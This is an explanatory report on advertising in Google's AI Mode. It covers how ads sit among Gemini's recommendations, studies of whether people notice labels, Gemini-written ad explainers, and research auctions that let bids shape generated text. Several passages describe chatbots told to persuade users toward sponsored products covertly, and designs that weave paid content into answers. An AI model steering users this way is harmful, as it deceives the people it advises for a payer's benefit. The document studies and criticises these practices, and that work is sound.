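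Brodie Clark, who posts about new layouts in Google Search, saw the change at the same time and called it Google's biggest step so far in making money from AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping Ads In AI Mode (New Style?)* (2026). He wrote that sponsored results could previously appear only at the end of the response. In late June, the account SERP Alert reported what seems to have been the same format on desktop computers for the first time.

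The coffee maker ad was probably a Highlighted Answer. MediaPost identified it as one, and Google had announced the format only five days earlier. Search Engine Roundtable was less sure how the ads appearing that week related to the formats Google had just named. But the ad's position matches Google's description, and Debra Aho Williamson, the founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, noticed that the text under it seemed to come from an AI rather than the advertiser, which is also a feature of Highlighted Answers. Williamson said this "blending of organic and sponsored" troubled her.

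Not everyone in the industry objected. Reed Donaldson, who works in business development at the marketing company QuinStreet, replied that ads are everywhere and that Google demotes ads that are irrelevant or lead to a bad experience. He saw no reason a brand shouldn't be able to pay for the position if its product meets a real need. Matt Gilbert, who runs the marketing firm Partnerize, was reminded of the "Branded Response" ads on Ask Jeeves, an early-2000s search engine that invited people to type whole questions. But he thought the stakes were higher now because AI increasingly shapes the decision itself.

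### Whether a paid item on the list is part of the answer

Kaziukenas accused Google of breaking AI's biggest promise to users. Google would presumably say that it had put a labelled ad next to an answer and left the answer alone. The dispute is partly about what counts as the answer. Spelled out, the case against Google runs like this:

1. Someone who asks which coffee maker to buy wants suggestions, so the list of suggestions is the answer, or at least its main part.
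2. An item that appears on that list, in the same form as the others and in reply to the same question, is one of the suggestions.
3. Google puts an advertiser's product on the list in that form.
4. The product is therefore part of the answer, and it is there because the advertiser paid.

The list is clearly the main part of the answer. Gemini's advice on how to choose a coffee maker is useful too, but most people will act on the names. Google more or less concedes that the ad is on the list, since it uses the words "on that list" and named the format a Highlighted *Answer*. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's ads and commerce business, told advertisers that "the best ads must be answers" when Google introduced the format.

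The remaining claim is that anything on the list in the same form as the suggestions is itself a suggestion. Google would have to reply that the label makes the form different. A newspaper can lay out an advertiser's page like an article, with columns, a headline and a photograph, but the page isn't part of the paper's reporting if "Advertisement" runs across the top. By the same reasoning, a list with one labelled card contains Gemini's recommendations and an ad among them.

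This is a good reply for readers who notice the label, because they can skip the card or give it less weight. For someone who doesn't notice it, the paid coffee maker is just another suggestion, and Google's classing it as something else makes little difference. Definitions alone therefore can't settle the argument, which depends on how many people notice the label and understand which item it covers.

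In October 2026, Google said that ads appear in "sections clearly labeled 'Sponsored'". That description fits a row of four ads under a heading better than a single card between two recommendations, which is a section only in a rather technical sense.

Kaziukenas also wrote, "Once ads appear mid-conversation they are influencing how users read the answer." This would be true even if everyone noticed the label. Suppose Gemini recommends one coffee maker for $90 and another for $180, and Google places an ad for a $400 machine between them. The ad doesn't change Gemini's text, but it makes the $180 machine, which had looked like the expensive choice, seem moderately priced. A reader may buy it for that reason without considering the $400 one. PPC Land adds that an unbroken list may make every item on it seem equally credible, regardless of how each one got there.

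None of this violates independence of the answer, which applies only to the text Gemini writes. Google can be right that ads don't influence its organic answers even if the ads beside them influence which coffee maker people buy.

This is a weaker complaint against Google in particular, because any ad near an answer could have some effect of this kind, even one at the bottom of the page. Readers also expect ads to try to influence them. But an ad in the list is part of the comparison the person asked for, and they will usually read it before they finish the recommendations. Both probably make the effect stronger, though nobody has measured it in AI Mode.

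### The label on ordinary results pages

Google enlarged its ad labels on ordinary results pages at about the time it began putting ads in AI Mode. In September 2025, according to PPC Land, Google replaced the separate label on each text ad with one heading for the whole group. Some people in the industry doubted that this was clearer. On October 13, Google launched a larger heading worldwide, "Sponsored results", which stays at the top of the screen as the user scrolls. The heading can also appear above or below an AI Overview. Shopping ads carry the heading "Sponsored products" instead.

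Google also added a "Hide sponsored results" control, which collapses the text ads with one click. A group never has more than four text ads. Readers who are unsure which results are text ads can click the control and see which ones disappear.

The "Sponsored results" heading and the hide control both work because the ads are grouped together. In the coffee-maker list, the heading would also label recommendations that nobody had paid for, so Google had to go back to tagging each ad, in a layout where the tag is easier to miss. Google could still offer a hide control there, since it knows which cards are ads, but its announcement of Highlighted Answers doesn't mention one.

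Google has also used the "Sponsored" label for things that weren't paid placements. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Label Search Results As Sponsored* (2025) describes an early 2025 test in which the label appeared on a set of suggestions that didn't look like ads. Ginny Marvin explained that advertisers paid nothing when people clicked the suggestions, and that Google had labelled them because they led to more commercial searches. Labelling too much is safer than labelling too little, but it makes the label less informative, because readers can no longer be sure that someone paid for the item.

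That June, Google tested a "Learn more about Sponsored results" link to a page on how its ads work, placed at the bottom right of an ad. Search Engine Roundtable approved of the idea in *Google Tests New Learn More About Sponsored Results Label* (2025). People may not use such links, though. One of the first experiments on ads in chatbots included something very similar.

### Whether people notice ads in AI answers

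Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked advertisers' products into its replies. They told participants, all in the United States, that the study was about the chatbot's personality. People used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, then used it as they liked for a few minutes. Some got no ads, some got ads without a label, and some got ads with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every reply that contained one. The researchers modelled the link partly on Google's search ads. Clicking it opened a box that named the advertised products and explained why the person was seeing them.

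The final sample was 179 people, of whom 58 had the version with the link. When asked afterwards, 27 of them said they had noticed the link and 29 said they had not. Only four clicked it. In the groups that saw ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer realised that these were advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed that the chatbot had chosen them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources, which made the replies seem more credible.

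A recognition rate of about one half is worrying, because every reply with an ad had the link and the average conversation advertised products nearly eight times. But the link made ads harder to recognize than a tag on a product card would. It applied to the whole reply, so even people who noticed it had to open the box to learn which products were ads. It also came at the end, after they had read the text. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, which is more than clicked the link. One asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a company it had mentioned three times.

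In a much larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. One group used a search engine, and the others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. In some groups it only put those books first, while in others the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

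Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased or had steered them towards certain products, and if so, which ones. Each person's detection score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
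|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants in the groups with placement alone had almost nothing to go on except the order, so their very low scores are less alarming than they look. The books had no label, the descriptions were neutral, and the software had picked the books at random. The result shows that people don't infer payment from position, at least in a short session. Google can't count on readers to recognise an ad from its position, so the label is necessary.

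The group that had both a label and a warning is more relevant to Google. Its average score was 35.1%, about double that of the group with the same persuasive chatbot and no disclosure. That is still low for people who had been warned that the chatbot would promote some products and could see which ones. The label also made little difference to what they chose. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, which was not statistically significant.

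The 35.1% figure comes from a question about bias, so it doesn't measure how many people noticed the label. Someone who saw "Sponsored" on a book, understood it and still thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have answered no and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people registered the label but didn't connect it with the way the chatbot was talking. The next stage of the experiment offers some support for this. Everyone chose between the book and a dollar, then was told which books were sponsored and chose again. In the labelled group, the share keeping their book fell by 5 points, about as much as in the groups that had seen no label, so people apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the label.

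The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much placement matters without persuasion. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected by chance, a real but modest effect. This result concerns only the promoted books, so it doesn't test Kaziukenas's suggestion that an ad changes how people see the items around it.

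No group in the study saw a labelled book with a neutral description, which would be the closest match to an ordinary shopping ad in AI Mode. The label and the warning also appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated.

### Where readers would rather have the ads

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where in an answer people would prefer an ad to be. They took 258 conversations with a chatbot, matched an ad to each one, and inserted it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The ads were typically 25 words long, in an answer of about 194. People compared two versions at a time on six questions, such as which read more naturally and which they preferred overall. The ads were unlabelled in one condition and labelled in another. This produced 18,576 judgments.

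The label changed the preferred position. Without it, people liked the ad best late in the answer. With it, they wanted the ad after the answer. The researchers summarised the comparisons by fitting a strength *v* to each of the four positions, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1 and a position with no advantage gets 0.25. If ties and the order of presentation are left aside, the model's probability that a reader prefers position *i* to position *j* is

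*v*ᵢ / (*v*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ).

When ads were labeled, the strength for overall preference was 0.364 for ads after the answer and 0.252 for ads late in it. Among readers who preferred one of these positions to the other, about 59% would choose after the answer. When ads were unlabeled, the strengths were 0.281 after the answer and 0.352 late in it, so about 56% would choose late in the answer. Both majorities are clear but fairly small. Ads before the answer did worst with or without a label.

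It seems that an unlabelled ad bothers people less when it blends in, while a labelled one interrupts them. Satisfaction may therefore be a misleading way to judge ad layouts. A company that adjusted its ads only to please readers could end up with unlabelled ads in the body of the answer, the kind people have most trouble recognising.

The result for labelled ads doesn't support Google's move into the list. Labelled ads placed after the answer did best on overall preference and on which ad people said they would be more likely to click. If that held in AI Mode, placing ads after the answer would suit both readers and advertisers. But Ai and colleagues tested advertising sentences in written answers, and people who want a coffee maker may feel differently about a product card in a list of products. The study also relied on what participants said they would click, and they knew they were judging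 ads, so it doesn't show how many would have noticed the ads unprompted.

People's stated views of such ads are mostly negative. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, surveyed 48 people in April 2025 and found that 64.6% considered ads in AI responses unacceptable, while 4.2% considered them acceptable. Several worried that they would miss hidden ads because they trusted the AI. The sample is tiny, and most respondents were describing something they expected to happen within a year.

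People can also make the opposite mistake and suspect payment where there was none. One person interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) wondered whether websites had paid for Microsoft's Copilot to cite them, since businesses can pay to appear in a Google search. The participant didn't know if this was possible but wouldn't have been surprised. Labels can help here too, but only if people trust that an item without one is unpaid. A carousel won't do much to build that trust when its heading leaves a professional reporter unsure which products are ads.

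### Earlier research on search ads

The problem is much older than AI answers. In 2014 and 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, studied whether people could recognise ads in search results and "native" ads, which imitate the articles around them. It published the results in 2017 as *Blurred Lines*. According to Manatt's *FTC Tests How Blurred the Ad Lines Are*, the researchers interviewed 48 people and tracked their eye movements as they looked at eight sets of web pages, half for desktop computers and half for phones. Four sets came from search engines and four from media sites.

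Twenty-four people saw the ads roughly as they had originally appeared, MediaPost reported. The others saw versions with clearer disclosures. The researchers had changed colours, fonts and background shading and, in one example given by the National Law Review, replaced "Sponsored" with "Ad". The FTC concluded that commonsense changes of this kind can "greatly increase" the likelihood that people recognise an ad, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) called the report "a mixed bag".

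The study had only about two dozen people in each group, too few to give precise recognition rates. But its main finding, that whether people recognise an ad depends partly on design choices, is plausible and still useful. Those choices are easy to change, so a low rate in one experiment doesn't mean that labels can't work. Google's current label uses the word that the researchers replaced, but they changed other things at the same time, so the study doesn't show that the word itself was a problem.

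### What is known about Google's own layouts

None of these experiments used AI Mode or an AI Overview, and the FTC's pages predate both by years. Tang and colleagues tested a link under a whole reply, Salvi and colleagues used a chatbot in a fictional bookshop, and Ai and colleagues tested ads written as sentences. Nobody has published a test in which people try to pick out the ad from a list of coffee makers like the one Kaziukenas got.

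The rates could differ in either direction. Google's users have seen the word "Sponsored" on its pages many times and may look for it out of habit, unlike people trying an unfamiliar chatbot. A tag on a single card also shows more precisely what is an ad than a link under a whole reply does. But the card looks like the ones around it, and people who have learned to find ads at the top and bottom of a results page may not look for one in the middle of Gemini's recommendations. Less usual formats, such as text ads written like the rest of the response, could easily be harder to recognize than product cards.

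Google could find out whether readers can tell ads from its AI-written answers, and it does test its labels, but what it has published about those tests doesn't answer the question. When it introduced the "Sponsored results" heading, it said that the new design helped people "navigate the top of the page more easily". Easier navigation doesn't show that people recognised the ads, and the claim concerns ordinary results pages.

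In October 2026 Google told advertisers that people click sponsored and organic items on AI Mode product lists at similar rates, Search Engine Roundtable reports. This is the most relevant figure Google has given for AI Mode. Google presented it as good news, but the rates could be similar because many people can't tell the two apart. They could also be similar because people see the label, look at the sponsored product and find it just as useful. People may even avoid ads, with Google making up for this by showing only those it thinks they are especially likely to click.

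Outsiders can't use advertisers' data to choose between these explanations, because Google doesn't report results from AI Mode separately. Even if it did, click rates alone wouldn't be enough. Google would have to ask people, soon after they used one of these lists, which products were ads.

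## Ads that Gemini writes

Advertisers traditionally write their own search ads. In several formats that Google announced in 2026, Gemini writes at least part of the ad and tailors it to the question the user has just asked. Even when such an ad has a clear "Sponsored" label and its own box, Google's AI is both giving the reader advice and describing an advertised product. Google hasn't said whether exactly the same model writes the ad and the answer beside it.

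### What advertisers supply and what Gemini adds

Google illustrates Conversational Discovery ads with a person who asks for low-maintenance ways to make their house smell like a spa or a rainy forest. The question doesn't name a product, and a company that sells scent diffusers has probably never written an ad for it. Gemini writes one on the spot, using the product features that suit the request. For this person, it might mention that the diffuser needs refilling only once a month, but not that it comes in four colours. Gemini also adds a short explanation of the product, as it does for Highlighted Answers, the paid items in AI Mode's lists.

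Much of the raw material comes from the retailer's product feed. Google says its explanation appears "alongside the advertiser's creative", meaning the advertiser's own material, so Search Engine Journal's *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* exaggerates slightly when it tells retailers that nobody writes ads for AI Mode because Google generates them from the feed. But its practical advice is sound. A feed that lists only a "Blue Shirt" gives Gemini very little information to use, so it helps to include the cut, cloth and fit. The guide also recommends stating what a product is not right for, which is useful because Gemini can't mention a limitation it has no information about.

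AI-powered Shopping ads work similarly on ordinary results pages, for large purchases such as fridges and televisions. When someone searches for an espresso machine, for example, Gemini selects the retailer's most relevant products and writes an explanation to go with them.

Direct Offers let Gemini put together the deal. Shops upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons. Google said in May that shops would soon be able to choose which products were eligible and set limits, and Gemini would then build an offer for each search, such as a bundle of products. Google says it wants to present the "most compelling" offer, which isn't necessarily the cheapest one the shop would have accepted.

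Business Agent for Leads is for businesses that want enquiries from potential customers more than immediate sales. Ads for these businesses usually lead to a form, but this format has a chat button, and a Gemini agent answers questions using the advertiser's website. Engadget's *Google is bringing new AI-powered ad formats to search* describes the agent as a chatbot that speaks as a company representative. Gemini may write more here than in the other formats, but its role is the easiest to understand, because a student who presses the chat button in a university's ad expects to hear the university's side.

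The table gives each format's status in May 2026, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026) and Google's announcement.

| Format | The advertiser supplies | Gemini adds | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Discovery ads | Product information and its own ad material | An ad built for the question, with an explanation | In testing in the US |
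| AI-powered Shopping ads | A product feed | The choice of products and an explanation | Due in the US later in 2026 |
| Direct Offers | Promotions, eligible products and limits | A deal for the particular search | Pilot since January; Gemini-built bundles "coming soon" |
| Business Agent for Leads | A website | Answers in a live chat | Open beta for US advertisers |

Search Engine Journal's guide, written some time after the announcement, still listed the Shopping format as due later in the year, with the date and location to be confirmed.

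### What an independent explainer would be free to write

Google calls the explanation in its two new AI Mode formats an "independent AI explainer as part of the ad". Gemini "evaluates and synthesizes" information about the product, so the advertiser evidently doesn't dictate the text. But people who rely on an independent review also expect that it could have been unfavorable to the product.

Suppose someone with a small flat and a sleeping baby asks AI Mode how to make good coffee at six in the morning, and the ad is for an espresso machine with a noisy grinder. An independent explainer, like a magazine reviewer, could mention the noise, add that a rival's machine is quieter and costs less, or even say that a cheap cafetière would do. A shop assistant on commission might admit to the noise, but will rarely tell a customer not to buy a machine at all.

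Google's Dan Taylor told reporters that an explainer can compare a product with information in the organic search results, according to Marketing Brew's *Google announces new AI Mode ad formats and agentic commerce tools*. Gemini can therefore use more than the advertiser's own claims, unlike an ordinary ad. But Taylor's description would also fit a system that includes a comparison only when it favors the advertiser's product.

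Google's pitch to advertisers is harder to reconcile with independence. On its page promoting ads in AI Mode, Google says it is building formats that "explain exactly why your product is the best answer to a question". The conclusion of such a text is set before Gemini processes any evidence. Google similarly says that the explainer in a Shopping ad will highlight "why your product may be the right choice". That description is at least consistent, because "may" leaves a little room for doubt and Google doesn't call the Shopping explainer independent. In AI Mode, Google seems to want the same ads to be both impartial and persuasive. Perhaps it means that Gemini argues for the product in the tailored part of the ad and then assesses it in the explainer. If so, readers have to work out which of the two passages is the impartial one.

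An ad can pass the relevance test even if the product is wrong for the person asking. An espresso machine is clearly relevant to a question about coffee, whether or not that person should buy one, and the auction also takes the bid into account. Google could reply that Gemini judges relevance before an ad appears, so an ad for an unsuitable product, such as the noisy machine, should be excluded, and the explainers people do see would be mostly favourable for honest reasons. This would be a good defence if "relevant" meant something close to "what a knowledgeable friend would suggest".

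Advertisers commonly pay per click, so they can benefit from an explainer that mentions a product's drawbacks. If a flattering explainer brought the coffee company 50 clicks at $2 each and five sales, while a frank one that mentioned the noise brought 30 clicks and the same five sales, the company would pay $60 instead of $100 for the frank version. It would save money because the explainer put off people who would have clicked and then changed their minds. Google would lose $40, at least until the company realised that its clicks had become more valuable and raised its bid. So both may be able to accept an explainer that mentions drawbacks, but neither gains from one that tells people to use a cafetière instead.

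Google could test the explainer's independence fairly easily by comparing, across many questions, what Gemini writes about a product in an ad with what it writes when it recommends the same product organically. Google has published no such comparison. If the explainer is independent, drawbacks should appear about equally often in the ads and the organic recommendations.

### Advice and selling in one voice

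Google justifies the explainer by saying that shoppers want to know how a product suits their own situation, which they can't learn from a slogan written for everyone. This is reasonable, because someone comparing espresso machines might have to read several long product pages to learn which ones fit under a low kitchen cupboard, and Gemini could put that in a sentence. Even Qiu and Mei, who criticise this kind of advertising, accept that people short of time may benefit when a system finds relevant products and summarises credible evidence about them.

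Google also cites a survey in which 75% of people reported making faster, more confident decisions using AI Mode. The market research firm Ipsos ran it for Google in December 2025, among 13,189 online shoppers who already used AI Overviews or AI Mode for shopping. People who found these products unhelpful had presumably stopped using them, so they were less likely to be in the sample. Greater confidence also may not benefit shoppers if the information behind it is one-sided. The survey took place five months before Google announced the explainers, so it isn't evidence that they help anyone.

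The main objection is that Gemini now both gives advice and writes ads, so readers may forget to be as skeptical of its pitch as they would be of a manufacturer's slogan. The ads can sound very much like the advice. Search Engine Journal tells advertisers that a Conversational Discovery ad "reads less like a banner and more like part of the conversation". Google promised that an ad would answer a person's question, and Engadget's writer sarcastically asked who hadn't dreamed of such a thing.

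Qiu and Mei argue that promotion within a trusted source can exploit people's expectation that an AI assistant gives independent advice. They mainly discuss products promoted in the answer itself, and a labelled ad is a milder case. But Google encourages the same expectation by calling part of the ad independent.

They also point out that recognising a promotion doesn't tell people how to correct for it, because they can't see what the system would have written otherwise. This applies to explainers too. Most people can allow for a slogan that promises "the perfect cup every time", but it is much harder to allow for an accurate paragraph about the machine's size, price and milk frother that doesn't mention the grinder.

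Much of this objection concerns how Google describes the text. If Google stated in the ad that its AI had written the text to promote the product, buyers would get the same information about cupboards and milk frothers and would know to read it as promotion.

### The sentence above the golf shoes

A simpler kind of Gemini-written ad text may already be in use. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail two screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about FootJoy golf shoes, which the search analyst Glenn Gabe posted on November 12, 2026. The answer mentioned a waterproof leather upper and replaceable spikes. It ended with questions about sizing, width, spike type, and whether the user preferred mesh or leather.

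A block labelled "Sponsored" appeared directly underneath. It opened with a sentence that could have been the next line of the answer: "If you're exploring these walking models, here are some options available from local retailers." Cards below that sentence showed four pairs of shoes, each from a different shop, priced between $89.98 and $139.99.

None of the four shops is likely to have written that sentence, since it also introduces the shop's competitors. Gemini probably wrote it, because "these walking models" refers back to the conversation, though Google could get a similar result from a template with a blank for the product type. Either way, the wording is Google's, and it presents the ads as a helpful next step in the conversation. Only the label indicates that the shops paid to be among the "options".

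The cards also only partly support the heading's claim that all four came from local retailers. Two had location pins, for Fairless Hills and Langhorne in Pennsylvania, and the other two showed no location. Those two shops may have had nearby branches that the cards didn't show. But if the claim was wrong, the mistake was in Google's introduction, not in anything visible on the shops' cards.

This is still a fairly harmless example. The label was in the right place, the sentence didn't praise any of the shoes, and a shopper who took it for part of the answer would have learned from the cards that it belonged to the ads. Microsoft calls the similar line that introduces ads in Copilot the "ad voice", according to Qiu and Mei. The name at least implies that the ads and the answer should have different voices.

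In the second screenshot, Gemini's organic answer relied on a manufacturer's sales copy for its advice, while the paid block below it opened in the style of an impartial assistant. The answer's source cards were entries from Google's own product database, the Shopping Graph, rather than links to reviews or newspapers. One of them read, "Our softest foam combined with premium leather delivers supreme comfort round after round," where "our" must mean FootJoy's. Nothing suggests that FootJoy paid Google for this, so the answer may have been entirely independent of advertising.

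### What a label for AI-made ads tells the reader

In July 2026 Google began allowing a second kind of label, which tells people that an ad was made with AI. According to Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), advertisers may put text or a symbol on images and videos that they generated or altered using AI. These labels are exempt from Google's rules against text overlays and watermarks. Advertisers can also disclose AI use through a setting in Google's ad tools, and Google may automatically label some material that its own AI tools produce. Google made the change because regulations in the European Union, India and New York require such disclosures for certain ads.

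A reader who sees the label on a picture of a living room learns that the room may not exist, which is useful when the picture is supposed to show how a sofa looks in someone's home. The label doesn't show how much of the picture AI changed, and an AI-made picture of a sofa can be more accurate than an ordinary photograph.

Google's notice covers images and videos but doesn't mention text. A Conversational Discovery ad could therefore have an AI label on its picture and a "Sponsored" label at the top, but nothing to show that Gemini wrote the words. The "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid for the ad, but not who wrote it. Most people probably assume that the advertiser did, as has usually been the case in advertising. To judge an explainer, a reader would need to know that Gemini wrote it, whether Gemini used anything besides the advertiser's information, and whether it was free to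 criticise the product, and neither label shows any of this.

### Auctions in which bids change the text

In Google's new formats, a bid helps an ad win its place, and Gemini then writes the text. Nothing Google has published about them suggests that a higher bid makes Gemini describe a product more favorably. However, researchers, including several at Google, have designed auctions in which bids also affect the generated text.

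The most radical approach is to auction every word. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picking one. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction in which each advertiser has its own model and the models' probabilities are averaged, weighted by the bids. If an airline bids three times as much as a hotel, the airline's model gets 75% of the weight at every step. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Google Research, and the fifth was a visitor there.

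Dütting and colleagues tried this with an invented airline and an invented resort, both advertising trips to Hawaii. When the airline had 100% of the bids, the text mentioned only the airline. As its share fell from 75% to 40%, the text promoted both, and at 25% it promoted only the resort. The blended text also contained mistakes. One version offered a week at the resort for $1,000, although nobody had given the models a price. When two competing hotels bid against each other, the text sometimes advertised a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was in the auction. They expected further training to fix the names, but *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* warns more generally that ads a model writes in real time are prone to invented facts.

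Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, auction larger pieces of text, such as sentences or paragraphs. Lahaie worked at Google Research and the other three at the University of Maryland. Many AI systems, before answering, retrieve documents related to the question and write from those. This design retrieves ads in the same way. For each sentence, the auction picks one ad at random, with better odds for ads that are more relevant or have higher bids, and the model works it into the text. If advertiser *i* bids *b*ᵢ and its ad has relevance *r*ᵢ, its chance of winning a sentence is

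*b*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all the advertisers. In one of their tests, the user asks for books similar to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and four invented companies bid.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookHaven | 3 | 0.87 | 2.61 | 54% |
| Velora | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 22% |
| MassMart | 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 13% |
| EspressoEdge | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 11% |

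The products add up to 4.83, so BookHaven's chance is 2.61 ÷ 4.83, or 54%. EspressoEdge, which sells coffee, has little to do with a question about novels and wins only 11% of the time. But the answer is three sentences long, and each sentence has its own auction. If the odds stay the same throughout, the chance that EspressoEdge wins at least one is 1 − 0.89³, or about 29%. If it triples its bid to 6 while its relevance stays the same, its chance per sentence rises to 27%, and its chance of winning at least one rises to about 60%.

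In a sample from a version with eleven advertisers, the model recommended *The Help*, a novel about racism in Mississippi, and likened its social issues to those that users of a brand of computer chip tackle every day. Hajiaghayi and colleagues marked that passage as less cohesive. They got better text by choosing three ads at once and letting the model decide where to put them, but revenue fell from 37% to 24% of the possible maximum.

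*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024), written by five researchers at Google Research, describes an auction in which advertisers bid for prominence rather than a place in the text. The auction divides a fixed number of words among the advertisers, and a model shortens each ad to fit. For the query "Learning golf", three ads with nearly equal scores shared 60 words, with 25 for a beginners' clinic, 20 for video lessons and 15 for a children's programme. When the children's programme had a much lower score, the split became 35, 25 and none, so readers wouldn't have seen it.

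Dubey and colleagues' summary consists entirely of ads, and Dütting and colleagues had in mind a space set aside for commercial content. In either case, Google could label the whole block "Sponsored" and leave Gemini's answer alone. But Hajiaghayi and colleagues' auction mixes ads into the answer itself, so its text depends on the bids by design.

Researchers outside Google have since taken this further. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, from Renmin University of China and Stanford, among others, do away with reserved spaces and let advertisers influence each word of the response. Their system aims to maximise roughly

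*V* − *βD*,

where *V* is the value of the finished text to the advertisers and *D* measures how far the writing has moved away from what the model would have produced without ads. The number *β* sets how much that distance counts, so a small *β* gives advertisers more influence. The user's interests enter only through *D*, on the assumption that the ad-free text serves the user best. Liu and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, where it increased revenue while keeping response quality high. *AdSteer* (2026) also adjusts the odds of each next word, but uses a switch that decides when to start and stop steering. Its conclusion is that sponsored content and response quality need no longer trade off against each other.

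None of this is evidence that Google uses such an auction in Search. Companies publish much research that never becomes a product, and Dubey and colleagues wrote that testing their design on real users was beyond the scope of their work. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no system in use that disclosed an open auction for inserting sponsored content into generated text. The papers show that people at Google have worked out in some detail how bids could shape generated text, so the lack of a method is probably not what is stopping the company.

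### Can software find ads woven into an answer?

If a company put unlabelled ads in its answers, software might catch the ones readers miss. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on 44,727 responses from Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of them. After training the detectors, the researchers imitated advertisers trying to evade an ad blocker, using newer models to write new ads in four styles. Some were openly promotional and some covert, some appealed to emotion and some gave reasons. A covert ad might mention a product as one option among several.

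The best detector found 99.8% of the original ads and 98.9% of the hardest kind, which were covert ads that gave reasons and were written by newer models. The simpler detectors did much worse. One of them, a random forest, found 91% of the original ads but only 43% of the hardest ones. The simpler detectors' results matter because an ad blocker would ideally run on people's own phones and laptops, where a small program is more practical.

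Even the best detector would give some false warnings in everyday use. In testing, it wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 responses that contained no ad, or 0.2%. If 1 in 100 real answers had a hidden ad, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of every 10,000 answers and wrongly flag about 22, so nearly a fifth of its warnings would be false. That is accurate enough to show that a service has a problem, but one flagged answer is weak grounds for accusing it. The detector was also noticeably worse at marking exactly which words belonged to an ad than at recognising that there was one.

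The test ads were artificial because no public collection of real ones exists. The researchers told the models to add a promotion to the original response without otherwise changing it, so each ad was a separate piece of text. An auction over every word could influence the whole answer, and the researchers didn't test the detectors on that. Detectors also rely only on the wording, which doesn't show who paid. An unpaid answer based on FootJoy's description of its "softest foam" might well look like an ad.

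Qiu and Mei identify a larger gap. The evidence on detection is about inserted advertising text, but payment could also affect what an answer emphasises or leaves out. If an advertiser's money led Gemini to drop a cheaper coffee maker from its list, a detector would find no advertising text in the answer.

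## Whether payment changes the answer

Readers couldn't spot the missing coffee maker, because every answer leaves out most coffee makers. To learn whether an advertiser's payment caused the omission, someone would have to compare Gemini's answers when the advertiser is and isn't paying. No published study of Google Search has done this by switching ads on and off. Several firms have instead checked how often advertisers appear in the answers their ads accompany, and found little overlap.

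### Independence as a test

Gemini's answer is independent of payment if changing who advertises or what they bid doesn't change the probability of any possible answer, given the same query, user context and unpaid information. If Oldmere, the invented jacket maker, appeared in 30 of 100 answers while it advertised and in 27 of 100 after it stopped, chance could easily explain the difference. Chance alone would very rarely produce a fall from 300 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000.

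Google doesn't write an AI Overview for every search, so a test of whether payment changes the answer has to count a missing Overview as a possible answer. Otherwise Google could withhold AI Overviews from its most lucrative searches and still pass.

The definition also treats Gemini as fixed at the time of the search. If Google had already trained it to give answers that earn more from ads, changing the current bids would make no difference, and the answers would look independent. The short-run question is therefore whether bids at the moment of the search affect the answer, and the harder, long-run question is whether ad revenue affects how Google builds and tunes the system.

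### SE Ranking's count of ads and sources

The largest published check on AI Mode comes from SE Ranking, a firm that sells search-tracking software. On June 30, 2026, it ran 50,032 commercial searches in the United States, about 2,500 in each of 20 subject areas. It chose keywords likely to produce text ads and left out product carousels, according to Search Engine Land. AI Mode showed a text ad on 14,733 of them, or 29.45% of the searches. Because of how SE Ranking picked the keywords, that figure doesn't estimate how often people see ads in AI Mode.

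Most of those answers carried two ads. TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries* counted 25,243 ad appearances from 2,930 advertisers. Ads appeared on 53.56% of keywords that cost advertisers $10 or more per click, compared with 24.33% of those under $2.

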